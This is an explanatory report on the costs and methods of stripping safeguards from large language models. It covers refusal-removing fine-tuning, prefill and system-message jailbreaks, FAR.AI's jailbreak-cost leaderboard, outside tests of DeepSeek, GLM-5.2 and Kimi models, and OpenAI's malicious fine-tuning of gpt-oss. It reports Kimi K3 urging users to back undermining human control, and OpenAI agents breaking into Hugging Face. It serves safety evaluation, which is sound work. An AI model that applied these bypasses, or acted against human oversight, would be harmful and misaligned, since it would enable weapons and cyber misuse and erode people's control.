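Computation grows more slowly than memory as models get larger, because very large models are often mixtures of experts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that parts of each layer in these models exist in many parallel versions, called experts, and a small router picks a few for each token, typically 2 out of 8 to 64. Every expert has to be in memory, but only the chosen ones run. A trillion-parameter model that uses 5% of its weights on each token does less arithmetic per token than Llama 3 70B.

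So fine-tuning at this scale should cost more than a few dollars but still be affordable for a small business. If the job took ten hours, which is a guess, renting three machines would cost $480. Labour would also cost more, because spreading a model over several machines takes more skill than using one GPU. But some people have that skill, since Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin edited refusals out of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

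Running the altered model is a bigger obstacle than fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning is a one-time expense, but the attacker has to pay for enough memory to hold the model for as long as it is in use. At the same rates, a month of continuous use costs about $11,500 for a model with one trillion parameters and $34,600 for one with three trillion. An attacker with a few questions can rent the machines for an afternoon, but the expense would be significant for someone who wants a private assistant that is always available.

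The attacker does get more for the money with larger models. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI's post about the toolkit with the 51 requests, reports that the gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them often widens as models get larger.

### Sharing the cost

Few users have to pay the full cost themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* notes that a server can switch between LoRA add-ons while it runs, so many customers with different add-ons can share one copy of a large model in memory. A group of attackers could share a machine in the same way.

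People can fine-tune a model without managing the hardware. *ALTO* (2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon and Google among the companies that sell LoRA fine-tuning as a managed service. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) did most of its training, on open models, through a service that charges per million tokens and requires no GPU rental.

A company that does the training can also inspect it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports paying OpenAI $17.42 and $37.95 to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on two everyday datasets. OpenAI's log included a safety evaluation, and the resulting models scored as less harmful than the original, while the open models in the study scored as more harmful after fine-tuning. Using a company's fine-tuning service may therefore restore some of the supervision that open weights remove,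 if the company checks the training.

The cheapest option is to download a model that someone else has altered, since the user then pays only to run it. Young found that other people had already published versions with the refusals removed for nine of the ten models in his study. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model. Spread over that many downloads, a $200 project costs about 1.3 cents per download. A single entry with 20 million downloads inflates the average, but even at 100 downloads the cost would be $2 per download.

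### The price of breaking a closed model

In July 2026, FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that ranks closed models by how much it costs to jailbreak them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 of them at random and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the test requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

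The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimates that finding one for either model, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

In FAR.AI's technical report, $58 is the average cost of a Grok jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and the team found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for biology. This contradicts FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which presents the $58 as the cost of an attack that worked on Grok in every domain.

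That average is simply the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who tries attacks in turn and stops at the first reliable one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried × attempts per attack

Most of the attempts go into checking how well each attack works. Distinguishing an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with conventional error rates, takes 103 test requests. A sensible attacker first tries each attack on 8 requests and runs the full test only if at least half succeed. If one attack in twenty passes this screen, the average is 8 + 0.05 × 95, or about 13 attempts per attack instead of 103. For chemical requests to Grok 4.5, screening lowers the estimated cost from $719 to $102.

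The choice of method changes the order of Grok's domains as well as the dollar figures. The announcement lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24. Under the fuller method, cyber costs $206, the most of the four domains in which Grok failed. The ranking of the models is the same under both methods.

The $14,000 figure is a minimum cost, calculated from a search that found no working attack. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would work. FAR.AI converts a limit of this kind into a minimum cost of $14,200. The same $14,200 appears for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it reflects how far the search went more than how strong each model's defences are. The announcement compares this minimum with the $58 average to show the gap between models. When the fuller method is used for both, the gap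 is at least 69-fold for cyber requests and 139-fold for chemical requests, which is still very large.

FAR.AI discloses most of the limits. Its dollar figures assume an attacker who already has its software, and its announcement calls them "not a price anyone would pay on a market". The team left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which cost more but can work better against strong defences. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), says the tests do not measure how useful the answers would be to a real attacker. The costs also exclude expertise, which made a great difference. The red-teamer's 500 attacks included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini.

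FAR.AI's $58 for Grok is about 23 times Volkov's $2.50 for Llama 3 70B, but the two figures cover different work, so the ratio does not show that Grok is 23 times harder to break. Volkov's figure is the computing bill for a method he already knew would work. FAR.AI's figure includes the failed attacks and the tests needed to confirm a success, but no training.

A jailbreak of a closed model also works only until the company blocks it, and every question costs money, whereas a fine-tuned copy of an open model keeps working. A fairer comparison with the $58 is FAR.AI's own test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the attackers also used only prompts and an API. They didn't need to search for a jailbreak, because one for the previous model was already on social media and still worked.

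## How outsiders test new open releases

When a developer publishes the weights of a strong new model, outsiders usually attack it within weeks, sometimes within days. They include security companies, non-profits, government institutes and occasionally lone researchers. They have no common protocol, but most follow part of the same sequence, starting with the methods that need the least access.

Outside testers first send harmful requests in plain words, which gives a baseline and exposes models that have had hardly any refusal training. Then they try existing jailbreaks, which takes little work because the prompts are already written. Finally, they try attacks that require control of the system message, the start of the model's answer, or the weights. A model can do very well at one step and very badly at the next. Few teams publish results for all three steps, which is one reason two tests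 of the same model can seem to contradict each other.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the 50 requests

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, in January 2025. Later that month, Cisco published a safety test of R1 by researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a security firm that is now part of Cisco. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 text items and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each one. The program found a jailbreak for every request. The team set the temperature to 0, so chance in sampling had little effect on the result, and people helped verify the jailbreaks.

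The 50 items in this test were harmful requests, and the program supplied the jailbreaks, so the result doesn't mean that R1 would have answered all 50 if someone had simply asked. Fortune (2025) was not quite accurate in describing the test as bombarding R1 with 50 common jailbreak prompts.

The same program succeeded on 96% of requests to Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and on 26% of requests to OpenAI's o1-preview. SecurityWeek reports a range of 36% to 96% for the models other than R1 and o1.

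Fifty successes out of fifty look conclusive, but they leave some room for doubt. Suppose R1 really blocks a share b of requests like these. The chance that it blocks none of 50 randomly chosen ones is (1 − b)^50. Setting this equal to 5% gives

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

So the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true blocking rate of up to about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, and FAR.AI used this shortcut to estimate a minimum cost for the closed models it could not break.

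R1 blocked none of its 50 requests, and Llama 3.1 blocked two. If the models were equally weak and blocked two of the 100 requests between them, both blocks would be Llama's about a quarter of the time, so the difference is too small to rank them. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be chance. Attacks on o1-preview succeeded 13 times out of 50, which puts their true success rate between about 16% and 40%.

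Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, may have compromised the model's safety. The test can't establish this because it compared finished models from different companies, which differ in many ways. Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly. One reader suggested a simpler explanation in the comments, that DeepSeek had put little or no emphasis on safety in the first place. Cisco also sells a product that tests models by similar methods, so it stands to gain from alarming results, although its figure for o1-preview shows that the method doesn't give every model a bad score.

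Palo Alto Networks, another security company, tested DeepSeek with three jailbreak methods that researchers had recently described, two of which spread the request over several turns of conversation. According to Computer Weekly's *AI jailbreaking techniques prove highly effective against DeepSeek*, all three produced explicit guidance on subjects such as stealing data and recording a victim's keystrokes, and the team needed little or no specialised knowledge. The company conceded that some of this information is easy to find online. At about the same time, FAR.AI removed the refusals from a distilled version of R1 by fine-tuning.

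### Old attacks on newer DeepSeek models

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, ran a broader comparison. It tested DeepSeek's R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1 against four US models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

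TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives slightly different ranges, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the US models. It also reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of the weights, not through the companies' own services. That is unlikely to be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public, so CAISI probably compared DeepSeek models run from bare weights with some US models run on their developers' servers.

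The announcement was openly political, with the Commerce Secretary citing the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The agency may have chosen tests that suited this message, but the choice would have to be very lopsided to produce a gap of 86 percentage points. The US models included gpt-oss, which is open-weight, so the gap is not simply between open and closed models, although NIST's summary gives only a combined figure for the US models.

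DeepSeek's next major release, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did much better on plain requests. In May 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI asked it about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it blocked every request. That test alone would have wrongly suggested that DeepSeek had solved its problem.

FAR.AI went on to three attacks, each of which needed more access than the one before:

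| Attack | What the attacker must control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak that simulates a test mode without restrictions | User prompt | 100% |
| A jailbreak that claims special authority | User prompt and system message | 99.6% |
| A fake safety assessment, placed at the start of the answer | User prompt, system message and start of the answer | 99.6% |

Every attack achieved at least 98% compliance in every subject, and the attacked model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

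The most embarrassing result for DeepSeek, in the first row, came from a jailbreak found on social media. It was written for DeepSeek-V3.2, and FAR.AI used it unaltered on V4-Pro. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any changes DeepSeek may have made to its safeguards did not deal with an attack that was already public.

The attacks went through DeepSeek's own API, so the failure involves the service as well as the model. DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro to refuse requests that use this jailbreak, and it could have screened its API for the jailbreak's fixed text. Either it did neither or its attempts didn't work. The attack is also easy to use on a large scale, because an attacker can paste the same text in front of any request.

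FAR.AI didn't say how many requests it tested, though a rate of 99.6% requires at least 223 answers if it is a simple proportion. A more serious weakness is that it gave results only for V4-Pro, so a reader can't tell whether the model was unusually weak or the attacks were unusually good.

FAR.AI's July leaderboard, on which two of four closed models resisted attack, offers a limited comparison. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks with about fifteen minutes of searching, and that every weakness found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. Old attacks therefore still work on some closed models too, and developers can stop many of them if they make the effort. But the leaderboard's attacks differed from the three used on DeepSeek, so the two sets of results can't be combined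 into a ranking. Many of the known defences are also filters outside the model, which don't protect downloaded weights.

### Requests that don't sound malicious

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Two outside tests of its refusals had seemingly opposite results.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive-cyber tasks and biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), however, found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, even when they used a known jailbreak.

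The wording of the tasks probably explains most of the difference. CAISI wrote 30 cyber requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It tried 30 public jailbreaks on every model and reported the most effective one for each. The most effective jailbreak for GLM-5.2 got it to comply fully with only a low percentage of requests. CAISI also counted how many of the relevant keywords each answer contained. The best jailbreak tended to lower that count, so the answers an attacker got might have been vaguer.

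CAISI's other cyber test involved no stated criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 worked as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. In each of 10 tasks, it received a vulnerable version of a Chrome browser component, along with the patch that fixed the flaw, and had up to 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it could. It never refused. By the formula used above for R1, no refusals in 10 tasks is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to 26%. The result still differs greatly from the one on the 30 requests, and it agrees with SaferAI's.

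GLM-5.2 thus seems to respond more to the purpose a user states than to the activity. An attacker can take advantage of this by leaving the purpose out. But it isn't obvious that the model should refuse such tasks, because security researchers build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. In that investigation, the willingness that SaferAI's test counts as a safeguard failure helped the victim of a real attack.

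CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than the US ones. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail, but not accuracy. It tested the US models with the filters that ordinary customers get, and GLM-5.2 with no filter. This is a reasonable way to compare how easy the systems are to misuse, since each ran as people would encounter it, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the models' training and how much from the filters.

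GLM-5.2 clearly did well in CAISI's test of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document, hoping that a model working on someone's behalf will obey them. None of 31 public attacks ever succeeded on GLM-5.2. In the 2025 evaluation, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on US frontier models. An automated search for new attacks took longer to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but less time than against the closed US models.

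Hijacking is a different problem from refusal because the user is the victim, but the result is still a reason not to treat Chinese open-weight models as equally weak. CAISI reached a similar view on jailbreaks and called GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese models it evaluated. It described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it had tested only prompts, not abliteration or other changes to the weights.

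### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, as a hosted model on 16 July 2026. A week later, four days before the weights came out, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. They mention no jailbreak, so plain instructions were apparently enough.

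How much this matters depends on how good the model is at cyberattacks. On 41 tasks of the kind CAISI had given GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best US models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The simulated network attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

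The two institutes ran the US models with their outer safeguards switched off because they wanted to measure ability. Their results therefore rank the models by ability and include no refusal rate for the US models to compare with Kimi K3's.

In August, a lone auditor reported more reassuring figures in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026). The audit tested four models on StrongREJECT, where lower scores are safer. Kimi K3 scored 0.048, close to GPT-4o's 0.053. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst, at 0.203. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, at 0.032, although FAR.AI had bypassed its refusals almost every time three months earlier.

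Agarwal calls the audit's prompts "adversarial", but the run on Kimi K3 had 313 items, the same as the number of plain requests on the StrongREJECT list. If Agarwal sent each request once, with no jailbreak added, the test belongs to the first step of the sequence. The low scores would then be consistent with FAR.AI's finding that V4-Pro blocks direct requests, but they would not show how well Kimi K3 resists attacks.

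If the prompts did contain jailbreaks, the results are a counterexample, at least for the jailbreaks used. They would show, as CAISI's results on GLM-5.2 do, that a public attack can fail on a particular model. One person did the audit, and some figures in its appendix do not match the main text, so it can't settle the question alone. Agarwal has published the logs, so others can check.

A model's ranking can also depend on whether testers send single messages or hold longer conversations. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested closed models for Cisco both ways and got two different rankings. A model that does well on a list of single requests, such as StrongREJECT, may do much worse against an attacker who keeps talking.

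In July 2026, Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI, also got past the refusals of two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. After a series of complex instructions, the models discussed biological weapons and assassinations, and even volunteered ideas. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* notes that the researchers did not establish whether any of the information would work. Moonshot told the BBC that it was reviewing the findings. It had written to Mindgard that its models generally refused such requests at a high rate in internal tests, as the Romanian broadcaster ProTV reports in *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*. Moonshot and Mindgard may both be right, because a model that refuses plain requests can still be jailbroken, as happened every time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had refused every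 plain request.

Mindgard first emailed Moonshot on 27 July, the day the weights of Kimi K3 came out. It wrote again about a week later and published its findings on 12 September. Mindgard says it heard from Moonshot only after the BBC had contacted Moonshot. During this time, anyone could download the weights, and a later fix would not change the copies they had downloaded.

### One opening for every request

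Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has about three trillion parameters. The company said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data, and it promised to release the weights by 4 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. FAR.AI published its test five days after that deadline.

Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, using the same short text for every request, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

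As with V4-Pro, the model refused nearly all plain requests but barely resisted a simple attack. If the 0.3% is a simple proportion, it comes from at least 286 answers, so the good result on plain requests is not due to a small sample. The 99.4% is the highest figure, and the average may be lower.

Most notably, an attacker can reuse one fixed opening against K3.1 Pro. FAR.AI's February prefill study mostly used openings written for each request, and its best single strategy reached 92% on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking. An attack published in February against one Kimi model therefore worked, in simplified form, on another in November. This does not prove that the newer model is weaker, because the requests and the grading may differ and FAR.AI may simply have become better at writing prefills.

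Most of the 2026 results concern models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, and the differences among those three are a good reason not to extend the findings to other developers without testing. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 the same week that Moonshot released those of K3.1 Pro. None of the success rates given here is for Mistral Large 4, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 or Meta's Muse Glimmer.

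### Testing the weights or testing a service

A test of the developer's service measures any protections the developer has put around the model as well as the model itself, although people often speak of testing "Kimi K3" or "DeepSeek" as though each were a single thing.

| Model | Tester | What the tester ran | Attacks tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | NIST | Downloaded weights | A common jailbreak |
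| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Struppek and colleagues | DeepSeek's own API | Two jailbreaks and a prefill |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Downloaded weights, on CAISI's servers | 30 public jailbreaks |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | A hosted copy, before the weights were public | None mentioned |
| Kimi K3 | Agarwal | Moonshot's service, and the official weights on another company's servers | The StrongREJECT list |

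Cisco did not specify which form of R1 it had attacked.

In Agarwal's audit, Kimi K3 appeared to refuse 98% of unsafe requests and 70% of harmless ones when tested through Moonshot's own service. When another company hosted the weights without a filter, the figures were 86.5% and 4%. Most of the service's apparent refusals of harmless requests were empty replies, which Agarwal attributes to a filter that Moonshot places in front of the model. The same filter blocked 93.1% of a set of multiple-choice biology questions. Anyone who tested only the service would have overestimated how often the model itself refuses both kinds of request.

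Other results differed just as much. In one test, Agarwal measured how often Kimi K3 tried to persuade a user to support undermining human control. It did so in 7% of cases on Moonshot's service and in 95% with the unfiltered weights. The model also reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not with the unfiltered weights, so the audit can't show how much of the difference came from the filter and how much from the reasoning. The audit also gives a single StrongREJECT score for Kimi K3 without specifying which version was tested.

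Tests through a developer's service and tests on downloaded weights support different conclusions, because the service's filters and monitoring can only make attacks harder. An attack that succeeds through the service should also succeed on the bare weights, provided that the service runs the same model. FAR.AI's results on V4-Pro therefore apply to downloaded copies, even though FAR.AI never downloaded one. A refusal through the service doesn't show that the bare weights would also refuse, because it may have come from a filter.

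Tests on downloaded weights show what an attacker with the hardware can do, but they don't cover the filters that a website or app may add. Most people use models through a website or app, where a good filter may make even a vulnerable model fairly safe. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own API might have given different results. For GLM-5.2, it ran the compressed version that Z.ai itself appears to serve, and it reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that its own set-up wasn't making the model worse.

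Whether testers use a hosted service or a downloaded copy matters most for attacks that need extra access. The prefill attack that worked on Kimi K3.1 Pro requires writing the start of the model's answer, so it will fail on a service that doesn't let customers do this. The success rate for users of such a service would be closer to the 0.3% for direct requests, unless some other jailbreak works. Someone with a downloaded copy can use the prefill, which takes only a few lines of text and succeeded 99.4% of the time.

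## How developers test open models before release

Developers can run the same attacks as outside testers before release, while they can still change or withhold the model. Outsiders usually publish their tests after people have downloaded the weights. Many developers have instead reported how often the finished model refuses harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* cites Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples, and objects that these figures describe only the released version. If someone can remove the refusals for a few dollars, developers should assess the model without them.

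### Refusal tests and worst-case tests

A refusal test measures how often a model declines harmful requests. A worst-case test measures how dangerous a model someone could make out of it. In symbols, the quantity of interest is

worst case = the largest value of D(a(θ)) over all changes a in A

Here θ is the released weights, which are all that a refusal test evaluates. The set A contains the changes the assumed attacker could afford, a(θ) is the model after one of those changes, and D measures dangerous ability.

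The answer depends on the attacker, because a bigger budget makes A larger. A contains far more changes than anyone could try, so nobody can calculate the maximum exactly. Developers try some of the changes and use the highest result as a lower bound. One attempt that produces a dangerous model is enough to show that the attacker could make one, but if every attempt fails, the model may be harmless or the testers may not have tried hard enough.

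The two kinds of test can give opposite impressions of the same model. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score roughly 20%. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while a copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do better at biology scored above the experts.

### Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

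OpenAI published its study in August 2025, on the day it released gpt-oss. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know before the release whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. High is a level in OpenAI's own risk framework, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating a known biological threat.

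The study assumes a strong attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train an existing one much further. Even $1 million, the smallest seven-figure budget, is 400,000 times the $2.50 that Volkov needed to remove the refusals from Llama 3 70B, but this attacker wants to add ability as well as remove refusals.

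OpenAI did both with reinforcement learning, using the same training software as for its own reasoning models. For biology, it rewarded the model for complying and for answering specialist questions correctly, and let the model search the web during training. In early trials, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team built extra training data for that skill.

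The team then compared the result with three open models and with a version of o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model, that had no refusals.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is rarely written down | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
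| Long-form questions about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly above all three |

For the last test, which was new, biologists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used in the laboratory and that nobody could find online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. The original gpt-oss also beat the other open models on this test, so malicious fine-tuning does not account for the fine-tuned model's lead over them. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures.

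SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On these, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with web access. This is somewhat less reassuring than OpenAI's summary, which says the model underperforms o3. But OpenAI had judged o3 itself to be below High, so a model that tied with o3 would also be below it.

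Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the web browser. Removing refusals is cheap and people routinely connect models to the web, so an attacker with far less than $1 million may be able to reproduce much of the worst case. The team also used more computing on each multiple-choice question by having several copies of the model answer it and taking the most common answer, but this did not raise the scores.

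The cybersecurity training achieved even less. OpenAI trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. The score on those rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any test. On five simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model scored zero without hints.

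One reason is that the original model had never refused any of the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access didn't help either. The trained model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from waiting on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on general skills of this kind, and training on a few hundred puzzles did not fix the remaining weaknesses.

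The team also tried training on successful solutions from another model and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. No alternative method added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts help more, but the gains come slowly. The team estimated by extrapolation that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone searching published software for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would probably set off an alarm.

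OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. The company also found that on most biology tests, at least one other open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI released the original weights but not the maliciously trained versions.

### How much the gpt-oss study can show

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* lists many of its own weaknesses, which bias its estimate in different directions. Several make the estimated worst case too low. The training sets were small and had gaps. For example, they included plenty of code-breaking puzzles but no real undiscovered software flaws. The model also worked with basic tools, although earlier research had found that more elaborate setups, such as splitting a task among several copies of the model, improve results.

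The comparison with other open models makes gpt-oss look further ahead of them than it was. OpenAI did not train DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 for harm or give them the tools it gave gpt-oss, so their scores understate what an attacker could do with them. The study therefore errs toward overstating how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had, but not toward overstating an attacker's ability to bring it to High.

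OpenAI also did not test what an attacker would gain by putting back the text it had left out of gpt-oss's pretraining data. It had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, the team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology. The team suggests that an attacker might therefore gain little by restoring the missing text, but acknowledges that more pretraining, including on the filtered documents, could raise the model's abilities further.

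Several of the tests also have margins of error a few points wide, so a lead of 3 to 5 points deserves little weight. Most of the questions are harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack. A model that fails them probably lacks skills an attacker would need, but passing doesn't show that it could help a novice build a weapon.

However careful OpenAI's testers were in August 2025, an attacker in 2027 can use techniques they did not have, because training methods improve and newer models can produce better training data. By then it will be too late for OpenAI to withhold the weights.

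The testing was also only partly independent. OpenAI set the threshold, carried out the attack and made the decision, while SecureBio and others gave advice or ran tests. Outsiders cannot repeat the main experiment exactly because it depended on internal data and software. Releasing the altered weights would make the results easier to check, but it would also give those weights to attackers.

### The safety gap

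FAR.AI proposed a simpler measure, the safety gap, that any developer can calculate. It is the difference in a model's effective dangerous capability before and after someone removes the safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* defines effective dangerous capability as the model's ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests.

Measuring it directly would take a set of realistic harmful questions with answers checked by experts. FAR.AI knew of no such set, and publishing one could be dangerous. It uses two separate tests instead and multiplies the results:

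effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = (accuracy × compliance, after removal) − (accuracy × compliance, before removal)

Accuracy is measured with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge useful for an attack. Compliance is measured with 1,111 openly harmful requests in the same three fields, and the StrongREJECT judge classifies whether the model complied with each one.

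A model that refuses a multiple-choice question would otherwise seem not to know the answer, so the toolkit compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the first token of its reply. It counts the most likely letter as the answer, even if the model would have written a refusal.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. They assume that removing the refusals does not change what the model knows.

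| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 75% |
| Compliance before removal | 10% | 10% |
| Compliance after removal | 95% | 95% |
| Effective dangerous capability before | 0.04 | 0.075 |
| Effective dangerous capability after | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Safety gap | 0.34 | 0.64 |

Both models comply with 10% of harmful requests, so they would appear equally safe on a refusal test. Without refusals, the large model is nearly twice as dangerous by this measure.

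FAR.AI found the same pattern in real models. It tested the Llama 3 family from 1 to 405 billion parameters and the Qwen2.5 family from 0.5 to 72 billion. The gap widened as the models grew. For the Llama 3 biology results, FAR.AI removed the refusals by fine-tuning on the toolkit's 51 harmful requests.

This result follows partly from the formula. If removing refusals leaves accuracy unchanged, the gap equals accuracy multiplied by the rise in compliance. Larger models generally know more, so their gap will be wider unless their refusals are harder to remove. In the experiment, any extra resistance in the larger models was too small to offset their extra knowledge.

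A model with a narrow gap can still be dangerous. Suppose another large model has the same 75% accuracy but hardly any refusal training, and complies with 90% of harmful requests from the start. Its gap is only about 0.04, yet after removal it is exactly as dangerous as the large model in the table. The gap measures how much the developer's safeguards had reduced the danger, but the level after removal is more useful for deciding whether to release a model.

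The measure has other weaknesses. A model that complies with every request and guesses among four options would score 0.25. Multiplying two averages also assumes that a model knows as much about the requests it refuses as about those it answers. And choosing the right multiple-choice answer is much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure, a task on which even the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than experts.

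Developers can use the toolkit to remove refusals either by fine-tuning a model or by deleting its refusal direction. FAR.AI found that deletion lowered the quality of answers to ordinary questions less than fine-tuning did. The toolkit supports neither method on a model spread across several machines, so the largest open models of 2026 would need other software.

### Apertus 1.5 and its outside evaluators

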